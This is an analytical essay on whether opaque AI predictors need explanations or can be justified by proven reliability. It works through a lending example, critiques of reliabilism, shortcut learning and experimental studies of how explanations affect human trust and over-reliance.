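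The lender has better grounds for these approvals than most loan officers have for theirs, and an explanation of the predictor's scores would add little. Under the common argument, the lender still must not use the predictor until someone can explain its scores, which is hard to believe. Baron and Robertson seem clearly right about this case, and the case is enough to refute premise 3 as a general claim. In Shen's terms, the contract is accessible, because the lender has plenty of cases of the kind it cares about and can measure how well the predictor does on them.

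The same record is much weaker support for refusing our applicant. This lender never lends below 0.70, so none of its 2,000 borrowers had a score like hers. It could approve a small random sample of applicants who score around 0.62 and see how many repay. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of why the predictor gave 0.62 would not show whether 62% of such people repay. Overall figures can also hide errors about small groups of borrowers. Lenders could report results for each relevant subgroup and say where predictions are less reliable, as *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, asks developers to do.

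A second lender opened last year. It has outcomes for 50 borrowers with scores in the same range, and 36 of them, again 72%, repaid. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 60% to 84%, so the lender cannot tell whether it is making or losing money on them. Interest rates have since doubled. Waiting for more outcomes would narrow the range, but many of those outcomes would come from loans made before rates rose. So the lender has to infer how the predictor will perform in conditions where nobody has tested it.

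Explanation is worth more here. Suppose the lender alters some files and finds that the predictor gives much higher scores to people with a variable-rate mortgage, because homeowners in the old files nearly always repaid. Anyone who knows what has happened to interest rates can see that those scores are now probably too high. The lender can act on this before any homeowner defaults, whereas with only a track record it would discover the problem through its losses. The lender needed to know what the predictor was responding to, but it could find that out without looking inside the network.

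Fan's side has the stronger argument about the second lender, at least if "explanation" includes what one can learn by running a predictor on altered files. But finding one fault does not show there are no others, and even after a careful search the lender might have too little evidence to trust the predictor. In that case, it could keep its loans small, have its loan officers assess each application independently, and compare their judgements with the scores as the new loans come due.

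## Proven reliability as a substitute for explanation

If ten good years can entitle a lender to use a predictor that nobody can explain, proven reliability might replace explanation elsewhere too. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) discusses several philosophers who think so: Alex John London, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, and Maya Krishnan. Buijsman reads them all as judging a procedure by its results. John Rawls took a similar view of criminal trials, holding that the procedure sometimes goes wrong but is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. None of the four describes their position quite this way, and their arguments have different weaknesses.

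### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

London starts from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. His argument can be set out in five lines:

Premise 1: Doctors may use a treatment that careful tests have shown to work, even if nobody can explain why it works.

Premise 2: Where knowledge of causes is poor, as in much of medicine, test results are a safer guide than explanations.

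Premise 3: Researchers can test a predictor's accuracy, much as they test a treatment.

Premise 4: Less accurate predictors harm patients, through missed diseases and unnecessary tests.

Conclusion: Where knowledge of causes is poor, doctors should not prefer a less accurate predictor because it is easier to explain.

The history of breast cancer surgery supports the second premise. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. A plausible explanation had made doctors more confident in an operation that did needless harm.

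The third premise needs more care. Drug trials compare patients who get the drug with patients who do not, but developers usually test a predictor on old cases held back from training. Such tests show how well the predictor matches past outcomes, but not whether anyone is better off when doctors use it. London accepts this. He wants trials that compare predictors with ordinary care, and he would restrict each predictor to the tasks it has been tested on.

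A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium cannot say how it works, but she can say why she gave it to a patient who has had several episodes of mania. If an opaque predictor supplies the diagnosis, however, she may be unable to give that reason either.

The conclusion applies only partly to lending. People have a fair idea of why borrowers default (they lose their jobs, fall ill or owe more than they can afford), so a lender can recognise a bad reason for a score more easily than a psychiatrist can recognise a bad theory of how lithium works. Lenders may not have to sacrifice accuracy for explainability either, since Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between the two.

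### Computational reliabilism and its indicators

Durán and Jongsma rely on Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, a theory of justified belief. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the theory with two birdwatchers who both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. One is a novice who is guessing, and the other is an expert who recognises the bird but could not say exactly how. According to reliabilists, only the expert's belief is justified, because her way of identifying birds is usually right.

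Applied to algorithms, the argument is this:

Premise 1: A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain the process.

Premise 2: Some opaque algorithms are reliable processes.

Premise 3: People can find out which ones are reliable without looking inside them.

Conclusion: People can be justified in believing an opaque algorithm's output, and can have good evidence that they are.

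Strictly speaking, a reliabilist does not need the third premise. The expert birdwatcher does not have to prove that her eyesight is reliable. But a lender that had never tested its predictor would have no business using it on applicants, even if the predictor happened to be excellent. Durán and Jongsma therefore look for reliability indicators, which are signs that an algorithm is likely to be right most of the time. Durán sorts them into three types:

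- **Technical performance** covers how well people built, tested and maintained the algorithm. Our lender could point to its error rates and to checks on the debts in its files. Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, had bad indicators of this type. Its software was full of cryptic error messages, its makers tested it poorly, and it gave patients overdoses.
- **Scientific practice** covers the algorithm's connection with established knowledge and with people who have that knowledge. The lender might ask experienced credit analysts which facts belong in the files.
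- **Social construction of reliability** covers what other people make of the results when they debate them and try to replicate them. For a lender, these people might be outside auditors.

Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could expose some patients to other viral infections, especially those with weak immune systems. The team that proposed the drug largely agreed, and further laboratory tests supported its use. Much of the justification for believing the system's output therefore came after the system produced it.

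An algorithm can also be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, though reports suggest that IBM exaggerated it. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' judgements.

Durán admits that there is no settled way to weigh the indicators against one another. Durán and Pozzi add that people seldom have all the relevant indicators and may give too much weight to the few they have. A lender that knows its predictor's error rate and little else could easily give that rate too much weight.

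Durán and Jongsma's argument against explainers also counts against their own view. They objected that someone has to vouch for any method that explains a predictor, but someone also has to vouch for a validation test, which may be badly designed. If they can accept an established test without first testing it, they should be able to accept a well-tested explainer on the same terms. According to Ganapini (2021), *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* includes transparency among its indicators. Their view is more plausible as a claim that explanation is unnecessary than as a claim that it is no use.

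Ganapini also separates believing an output from acting on it, and reports that Durán and Jongsma do not want doctors to blindly follow even a reliable algorithm. The lender might be fully justified in believing our applicant has a 62% chance of repaying, but it would still have to decide whether that is a good enough reason to refuse her.

### Pursuing the aims directly

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that there is a black box problem at all. One complaint is that nobody has given "interpretability" a precise meaning for algorithms. Another, which Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of *Against Interpretability*, quotes, is that tracing the causes of an output does not justify it. It would be like answering a question about one's opinions with an account of which neurons were firing. The main argument has two premises:

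People often want interpretable predictors only as a means to something else, such as justified belief or preventing discrimination.

Premise 2: They can achieve these aims in other ways.

Conclusion: In those cases interpretability is not a requirement, and people who insist on it will overlook other solutions.

The second premise has to be checked separately for each aim. For justified belief, Krishnan gives the reliabilist answer. For discrimination, one can compare outcomes across groups and correct the predictor where they are unfair, without understanding how it works. This is convincing, because a predictor that never sees an applicant's sex can still refuse more women based on other facts in their files, and counting refusals by sex would show this more clearly than most explanations.

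The remaining aim is to resolve conflicts between a person's judgement and the predictor's output. Krishnan suggests that it is enough to know which facts the predictor used. If the loan officer knows that our applicant will finish paying off a debt next month, and the predictor's inputs include only the total she owes, he has a reason to overrule it. Buijsman doubts that this will work, because in experiments, showing people the importance of each input hardly improved their decisions. That evidence is indirect, since the officer needs only a list of the inputs, not their importance. But the list will not help him if he and the predictor use the same debts and give them different weight.

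### Detecting criminals from their faces

A good test case is the network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from ID photographs. They used more than 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted for them. The network achieved an AUC of 0.954, which means that if we pick one person from each group at random, it gives the convicted or wanted person the higher score about 95 times in 100. (Durán treats the figure as the share of photographs classified correctly, which is a different measure.) When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve, so the original network had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

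Anyone who thinks accuracy in a test is enough for reliability seems committed to believing this network. Durán, however, considers it unreliable because of the second type of indicator. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network has no connection with research on either. Yet Durán and Pozzi write that the same network can be deemed reliable because of its accuracy but cannot be trusted, since it would be unjust to send people to prison for the shape of their noses. These verdicts conflict on whether the network's results are poor evidence or only unjust to act on.

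The lack of a theory cannot be decisive, because that standard would also have ruled out aspirin before anyone knew how it worked. Durán allows that researchers can be justified in believing an algorithm that only finds patterns in data if they later test its outputs and fit them into what they know. The missing theory is therefore a reason to demand more evidence about faces and crime before believing the network, and Wu and Zhang did not have that evidence.

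Reliabilists also have a simpler objection, that criminals made up a much larger share of the photographs than of the population. Suppose, for illustration, that the network correctly classifies 90% of criminals and 90% of everyone else. Among the photographs, about 730 people are convicted or wanted, and the network flags 657 of them along with 112 of the others, so about 85% of its flags are right. If the police use it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 are criminals, it flags 90 of the criminals and 990 innocent people, so about one flag in twelve is right. An officer who believed the flags would usually be wrong, so reliabilists would call this way of forming beliefs unreliable.

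The labels are also a problem, as they are for risk scores that count prior arrests. A network that learned the prejudices of police and juries about faces could predict convictions accurately while being poor at predicting crime.

These objections rule out the actual network, but not one that really could predict crime from faces. Most people would still object to punishing anyone on the basis of such a network's predictions. Smart and colleagues conclude that reliability can justify believing a model's output, but that justifying its use where the moral stakes are high also requires robust human processes around the model. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) suggests that reliability may be a precondition of moral justification, because a model that is often wrong will almost inevitably treat people unfairly.

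### Right answers for the wrong reason

The main objection to relying on proven reliability is that a predictor can do well on tests for a bad reason. Suppose a hospital uses 1,000 chest X-rays to train a predictor to find pneumonia. Half of them carry a small printed mark because they came from a portable machine that staff take to patients too ill to walk. Of the marked X-rays, 90% show pneumonia, compared with 10% of the unmarked ones. A predictor could ignore the lungs, answer "pneumonia" for every marked X-ray and "no pneumonia" for the rest, and be right 90% of the time. It would also score about 90% on X-rays held back from training, since they come from the same hospital.

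Researchers call this shortcut learning. How much harm the shortcut does depends on how other hospitals use the mark:

| Hospital | Patients with pneumonia | Right answers | Pneumonia cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original hospital | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| One that marks every X-ray | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| One that marks no X-rays | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| One with the same patients and marking habits as the original | 50% | 90% | 90% |

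Where every X-ray is marked, the predictor labels every patient as having pneumonia and is right only about the 20% who have it. Testing it there would expose the shortcut immediately. Where no X-ray is marked, it labels every patient healthy, and its 80% accuracy might look respectable until someone noticed that it had found no cases of pneumonia. At the last hospital, a test on outside data would reveal nothing wrong.

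The developers could have caught the fault at the original hospital, where the predictor was wrong about all 50 healthy patients with marked X-rays and all 50 sick patients with unmarked ones. They could also have added the mark to an X-ray of healthy lungs to see whether the answer changed. But they would have had to suspect the mark first, and an explanation might have led them to suspect it.

Such shortcuts have occurred in practice. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), by the philosopher Thomas Grote, cites a 2021 study by Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They found that the systems relied on shortcuts instead of signs of the disease, and performed worse on X-rays from new hospitals. They also warned that testing a system at a new hospital may not reveal a shortcut, as in the last row of the table. Grote considers the threat to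 performance in new settings one of the two main problems with opacity in medicine, and thinks interpretable models deal with it better than reliabilism or post-hoc explanation.

Outside testing would have even more trouble with an older case. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that had learned from the records of pneumonia patients that those with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. But if a hospital had used the predictions to decide who could safely go home, it would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read, because they could correct the weight it gave to asthma.

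London replies that the predictions correctly estimated how likely patients were to die given the usual care, and that the error would have been to use them to decide who needed that care. This is true, but it does not make the problem easier to detect. Other hospitals also gave asthmatics extra care, so the predictions would probably have been accurate there too, and would have become inaccurate only once doctors acted on them. A trial of the kind London wants would have revealed the danger by harming patients. Anyone who knew some medicine and saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk could have noticed the danger beforehand.

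Durán treats the case as a failure of the third type of indicator, because physicians reject the model's assumptions about care. But physicians could object only after someone had noticed how the model scored asthmatics. Someone could notice this without looking inside a neural network, by comparing the average scores of patients with and without asthma, but not by checking accuracy alone.

A reliabilist can also deny that a predictor that relies on a shortcut was ever reliable. For Durán, reliability is a tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not come up yet, so a good record is not enough. The pneumonia predictor lacks this tendency even at the last hospital in the table, because it would fail as soon as the staff changed how they marked X-rays. Smart and colleagues give the example of dragonflies, which find water by its polarised light and get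 stuck in pools of oil because oil polarises light even more strongly.

This is a good answer, but it makes reliability much harder to prove, since a record covers only the conditions a predictor has met.

### Buijsman's reply

Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that only results matter, but replies that the relevant results are the final decisions. A predictor used for loans or diagnoses usually advises a person, and experiments have found that people sometimes rely too little on a predictor's advice and sometimes too much.

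Some of a predictor's accuracy can be lost when a person decides whether to follow it. Suppose a predictor is right on 80 loans in 100, a loan officer working alone is right on 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 56 loans and both are wrong on 6. They disagree on the other 38, of which the predictor is right on 24 and the officer on 14. If the officer cannot tell which of them is right and follows the predictor in half of these disagreements, he makes 56 + 12 + 7 = 75 right decisions. If the lender buys a better predictor that is right on 90 loans, the same calculation gives 80 right decisions, so a ten-point improvement in the predictor improves the decisions by only five points.

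The argument so far shows that accuracy is not enough, but not that explanations are needed or would help. Buijsman concedes that current explanation methods do little to improve people's decisions, and suggests that this is because they do not give people any real understanding of the system. Explanations designed for a particular task have done better in a few studies.

Buijsman also argues that good decisions over the long run depend on finding and correcting errors. Someone who contests a decision may accept all the facts and still object to the reasoning. Our applicant might agree that she owes 12,000 euros but argue that the debt should count for less because most of it is a student loan with low repayments. She cannot make that argument unless she knows that her debts counted against her, which she could not learn from data and error rates for the predictor as a whole.

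Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer have proposed a way round this, in which people suggest a different decision rule and the system has to justify its own. Buijsman objects that nobody knows an opaque predictor's exact decision boundaries, so it is hard to say how the proposed rule differs or why it would be better. Giving the applicant the result she wants does not by itself make a rule better.

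Developers need to find errors too. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, people could guess the cause from the moon's shape and colour. Subtler errors may leave no such clue. Buijsman admits that even a good explanation might not let developers fix the specific error, since they can do little to a neural network except retrain it on other data. Methods for altering its internal parts exist, but their effects are hard to predict. The need to find errors is therefore a better argument that explanation is useful than that it is required.

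There are also arguments that people should be able to understand and influence decisions about them even if the results would be no better, and Buijsman endorses these. Taken strictly, all these reasons together would rule out opaque predictors in high-stakes decisions. Buijsman stops short of that. What someone must be able to explain is the decision, and a person can often do so without explaining the predictor, provided its output is not too close to the decision itself. Three examples show what Buijsman has in mind:

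- A system for suspected sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, does not predict whether the patient has it. It suggests hypotheses and further tests, and the doctor can explain the diagnosis entirely by the results of those tests.
- In a Swedish breast-screening trial, one radiologist and one AI system examined each mammogram independently, instead of the usual two radiologists. Patients whom either of them flagged had further tests. The arrangement saved work and found more cancers.
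- A health insurer automatically pays claims that score above a threshold. Employees examine the rest without any help from AI. They pay many of them, and can give their own reasons for those they reject.

Our lender could copy the insurer by automatically approving applicants who score 0.70 or more. Our applicant scored 0.62, so her file would go to a loan officer who would not see the score. If he refused her, he could tell her why.

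This arrangement is attractive, but part of the explanation still depends on the predictor. If the applicant asked why an officer examined her file when her neighbour's loan was approved automatically, nobody could tell her. If only the AI system flags a mammogram, the radiologist cannot say why the patient has been called back. The loan officer would also know that he receives only files with low scores, which might make him stricter with all of them. The lender gives up some information too. If the scores are accurate and the officer can only guess, approving people who score 0.62 loses money on average, as it did when the lender set its threshold.

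### Testing the whole procedure

Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better decisions despite these difficulties, there is no objection to it based on results. Reliabilists can therefore agree that a predictor's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure, and instead measure the reliability of the whole procedure, including the people who use the predictor and the appeals that correct its mistakes. Reliabilism doesn't require the reliable process to be a piece of software. London's demand for trials that compare systems with ordinary care is consistent with this approach, and the Swedish study tested a radiologist and an AI system working together.

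Our lender could run a similar trial, randomly assigning applications to loan officers who use the opaque predictor, use an interpretable model, or work alone, with the same right of appeal for everyone. It would also have to lend to a small random sample of the people each group refused, to see which refusals were mistakes. If the officers with the opaque predictor decided correctly most often, the lender would have a much stronger case for using it than the predictor's test score alone. The trial would take years, and the lender could be confident in the result only while the predictor, the officers and the economy stayed much the same.

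## What explanations do to people's trust in experiments

Researchers have run smaller trials of this kind for years, mostly with volunteers who price flats, judge hotel reviews or read scans with a predictor's help. Some volunteers see an explanation with each output and others do not. The results bear on two easily confused questions: whether explanations make people trust a predictor more, and whether they help people follow it when it deserves trust and not otherwise.

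Suppose a predictor is right about 80 of 100 loan files, and a loan officer follows it 75% of the time whether it is right or wrong. He follows 60 of the 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. After the lender adds explanations, he follows it 90% of the time, accepting 72 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. He trusts the predictor more but is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If he does the opposite whenever he overrules it, he now makes 74 right decisions instead of 65, because most of the predictor's answers are right. If the predictor were right about only 40 files, the same explanations would lower the number of right decisions from 45 to 42.

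### Explanations and reported trust

Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. In a study where half the people got explanations and half did not, a correlation of that size would mean that a random person who got explanations trusted the system more than a random person who did not about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference. Atf and Lewis call the relationship moderate in some places and weak in others, but it is weak on the scale they use.

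The studies' results also differed, and about 78% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Based on Atf and Lewis's estimate of those differences, the true correlation in a new study could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.4. This is unsurprising, since they combined studies of decision trees and deep neural networks, with explanations ranging from SHAP values to written narratives. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the others used methods such as interviews and observation. The average therefore mostly reflects the trust people report and doesn't show whether the systems deserved more of it.

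Some of that trust has little to do with the content of an explanation. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped build a tool that showed their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of how the tool worked, but they trusted the tool largely because it was made by researchers rather than a company that wanted to profit from it.

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin recently found larger effects in an experiment that asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants learned how the AI worked, some learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. According to a November 2026 press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, explanations raised participants' confidence that the process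 was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. Explanations also lowered their intention to appeal, from 5.26 to 4.46 for those who learned how the AI worked and to 4.33 for those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

Even with an explanation, the average participant rated reliability only just above the midpoint of the scale and still leaned towards appealing. The researchers found that explanations worked mainly by making people feel respected, which accounted for 61 to 72% of the link with trust. But people can feel respected by a court that has made a mistake. Everyone in the experiment imagined losing, and the reported results do not separate rulings that deserved an appeal from those that did not. If our applicant's file contained another customer's debts, a considerate explanation of how the predictor works might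 discourage her from checking the file.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found something similar for fairness. In two experiments, ordinary people thought proceedings before an AI judge were less fair than those before a human judge, but the gap narrowed when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret or when it gave the parties a hearing. These participants, too, were judging imagined cases, and people who have actually lost a case or been refused a loan may be harder to reassure. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reviewed evaluations of AI in the UK justice system and found no study of how it affected people whose own cases had involved it.

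### Following advice when it is right and when it is wrong

To find out whether trust is well placed, researchers need cases with known answers and separate counts of how often people follow good and bad advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some participants saw a model that used only two facts about each apartment and displayed its weights. Others saw a model that used eight facts or hid its weights.

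People who saw the simple, open model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely than other participants did. Seeing a model's weights also made one kind of over-reliance worse, because people were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, such as badly overpricing an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted them.

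People can also ignore good advice. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Buijsman reports that participants first gave their own answer, then saw the answer of a system that was 86% accurate and could change their own. Although they earned extra money for correct answers, they kept their own in 72% of disagreements. Their accuracy was 53.9% with the system's help and 55.5% without it.

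Those figures are hard to reconcile. If the system was right about 86% of the reviews people saw, and its mistakes were unrelated to theirs, switching to its answer in even 28% of disagreements should have raised their accuracy by about eight percentage points. The system may have made more mistakes than usual on the reviews in the experiment. The result is therefore stronger evidence that people resist advice than that good advice doesn't help them.

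Professional recruiters had the opposite problem. Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 of them evaluate 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. According to Buijsman, recruiters whose system was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose system was right 75% of the time. Those with the more accurate system spent less time and clicked on less of the material. Experienced recruiters, who were more likely to think independently, did better than their colleagues when using the less accurate system but worse when using the more accurate one.

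Neither of these results depends on explanations, but both show what an explanation would have to correct. Telling people how accurate a system is, as Dorsch and Deroy proposed, does not seem to be enough. In a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues that Buijsman describes, people who were told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those who were told it was 60% accurate still agreed with it 75% of the time.

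In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely it was that each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The researchers then showed them predictions, some from an ordinary model and some from models they had deliberately biased, for example to find pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

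| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The biased models' heat maps highlighted parts of the image that had nothing to do with the disease. This could have alerted the clinicians to the bias, but it mostly did not. The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by eleven points, and the heat maps recovered about two of those, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

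Written explanations are easier to read than heat maps. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations on 208 people checking factual claims. For each of eight claims, participants saw a language model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could open. They could then use the verdict or decide that the claim needed more research. One group also read the model's reasons for its verdict, and another read what made the model more or less certain.

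| What participants read | Followed correct verdicts | Followed wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The explanations had no detectable effect on how far people trusted the model or how often they followed it, whether it was right or wrong. However, fewer of the people who had an explanation opened all the evidence. Participants still rated the explanations as helpful, so a lender that judged its explanations by asking its staff whether they liked them could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

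The experiment cannot rule out a modest effect. Each group made only about 280 decisions about wrong verdicts, and reliably detecting a fall from 35% to 30% would take about 1,400. Asking for more research also had no downside for participants, whereas a loan officer has a queue of applicants. One result suggests that people easily follow a weak signal. Participants used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty, although the researchers had balanced the claims so that certainty did not indicate whether a verdict was right.

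### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), suggest that so many experiments find no benefit because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by it, and most explanations take so much effort to use that it is easier to accept the answer or ignore it. In five studies, 731 people tried to find the right exit from a maze with advice from a simulated AI system. Explanations made little difference in easy mazes, where people could quickly check the exit themselves. Highlighting the route to the suggested exit reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, because following a marked route takes far less effort than finding one.

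Buijsman also cites de Jong and colleagues (2025), who tested partial explanations that leave some of the reasoning to the user. In both sets of experiments, explanations designed for the task made the system easier to check, reduced over-reliance and improved overall performance. Buijsman also cites a 2024 experiment by Spatola, in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. People who got bare answers relied on the chatbot more, and they kept relying on it just as much after its answers became less accurate.

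Experts also seem to benefit from being able to check an AI's answers. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players in tournaments where each team had two AI teammates. On some questions, the players first agreed on an answer by themselves, then saw each AI's answer, confidence and explanation, and gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final ones 81.7%. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time, so the teams did better than either the people or a typical AI system alone. They rarely switched from a right answer to a wrong one (1.7%) and somewhat more often failed to adopt an AI teammate's right answer (3.9%).

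Players switched away from wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues in the question. Players can check whether such clues fit. The best signs that an AI's answer was correct were coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question, but players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording. Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, and easier questions may have produced better explanations, so the explanations might not have caused the 12% increase.

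The appearance of evidence can also mislead people. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a review of controlled studies of how people use AI advice, reports that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can raise trust even when the cited source gives weak support. Some fact-checkers in Warren and colleagues' study found evidence more credible because it contained statistics, although they didn't know where the numbers came from.

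If the explanation lists debts of 12,000 euros as a reason for the applicant's lower score and links to the statement behind that figure, our loan officer can find out in a minute whether the debts are hers. But he can't look up today whether she would repay. A person can check a suggested route through a maze by following it to see whether it reaches the exit, but the loan officer has no similar way to check a repayment probability of 0.62. The successful experiments are therefore a good reason to expect explanations to reveal wrong entries in loan files, but a much weaker reason to expect them to reveal wrong predictions.

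### Showing people where a predictor fails

An explanation might also help by showing when a predictor is unreliable. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK who rated an AI system's judgements about 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, everyone saw the same score for the likelihood of melanoma, score for how reliable the prediction was, and map of the influential parts of the image. Beforehand, some people had seen examples of confident predictions, some had seen unconfident ones, and one group had also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the system's output.

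The researchers compared people's ratings with six measures of how well the system had performed. The examples made little difference. Learning about the system's limits changed how closely people's trust matched its performance on three of the six measures, and how closely their estimates of its accuracy did on four. Which lesions people saw mattered about ten times as much as what they had learned beforehand. These results weakly support disclosing limits. Because everyone saw the same panel, the experiment cannot show whether the panel itself helped.

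Ventura and colleagues also found no sign that people became better judges of the system over the 15 lesions, but participants were not told which lesions were really melanomas, so they had little to learn from. The trivia players found out how each AI teammate was doing as the games went on. When their AI teammates disagreed, the players picked the right one 27% of the time at the start of the tournament and 75% by the end. A lender's officers are more like the participants in the skin-lesion study, because they get little feedback and get it late.

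The same study casts doubt on how researchers measure trust. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy on separate scales, but the three ratings were almost interchangeable (correlations between 0.87 and 0.93). People filling in questionnaires apparently do not distinguish these ideas, though philosophers have good reasons to. Many of the studies that Atf and Lewis pooled relied on questionnaires.

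General instruction about a system can even make people perform worse with it. Buijsman describes a 2023 experiment in which 758 management consultants worked with or without GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have since surpassed. On a business problem where the model lacked important information, consultants who used it gave answers that were 23% worse on average than those of consultants who worked without it. Answers were 16% worse among those without training in using the model and 29% worse among those who had taken a short course. The training may have made them more willing to copy the model's output.

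Making people think about an explanation appears to work better than just showing it to them. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues on predicting diabetes, in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate. Because the two were combined, it is hard to say how much the explanations contributed. Asking people to commit to their own answer before they see the system's, as the trivia players did, can also reduce over-reliance, though it takes more effort.

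Explanations may be most useful to people who can change the model. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes a study by Bhattacharya and colleagues in which 70 healthcare professionals edited a model's training data and retrained it. Those who saw both the problems in the data and the facts the model relied on improved its accuracy more than those who saw only one. Loan officers can seldom edit the data or retrain the model, but they can report a suspicious pattern to a developer who can.

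### Were the explanations good enough?

Buijsman suggests that current explanations give people no real understanding. People who understand something can normally predict what it will do in new cases, but in some of the experiments with feature-importance scores and counterfactuals, explanations did not help participants predict the system's output for new cases either. If Buijsman is right, we can learn little from the experiments about the effects of understanding, because the participants never gained it.

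Good evidence supports the claim that the explanations were poor. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that even an expert can infer little from many feature-importance scores, so unsurprisingly, volunteers did no better. Afroogh and colleagues cite Hoffman's review of 34 systems from 2019 to 2021, which found that most gave shallow explanations. The most helpful kind, in which the user and the system adapt to each other, was the rarest.

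Written explanations may also be unfaithful. Sun (2026) stresses this danger too in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes the fact-checking experiment. In that experiment, the researchers prompted the language model to justify its verdicts. They generated the explanations of its certainty with a method designed to be more faithful, but these did not measurably improve people's choices either.

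Buijsman's inference is weaker where people did learn something. Kenny and colleagues report an earlier experiment by Warren and colleagues in which people predicted blood alcohol levels. After training, people who had seen counterfactual explanations judged 63.6% of new cases correctly, compared with 61.4% for those who had seen causal explanations and 59.0% for a control group. Existing explanations can therefore teach people a little.

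The experiment with apartment prices is a bigger problem for Buijsman. People who saw the simple, open model could predict its outputs better, so by his own test they understood it better, but they did not rely on it more wisely. Buijsman could answer that they understood how the model calculated a price but not when the calculation would go wrong. This distinction is fair, since someone can know the weight for bathrooms without realising that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment. However, if understanding a model includes knowing when it is wrong, then understanding improves reliance by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

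The successful experiments do not prove Buijsman right. A highlighted route helps someone check an exit from a maze, but it does not show how the AI system found the exit. People in those experiments made better decisions because they could verify the answer, which did not require understanding the system.

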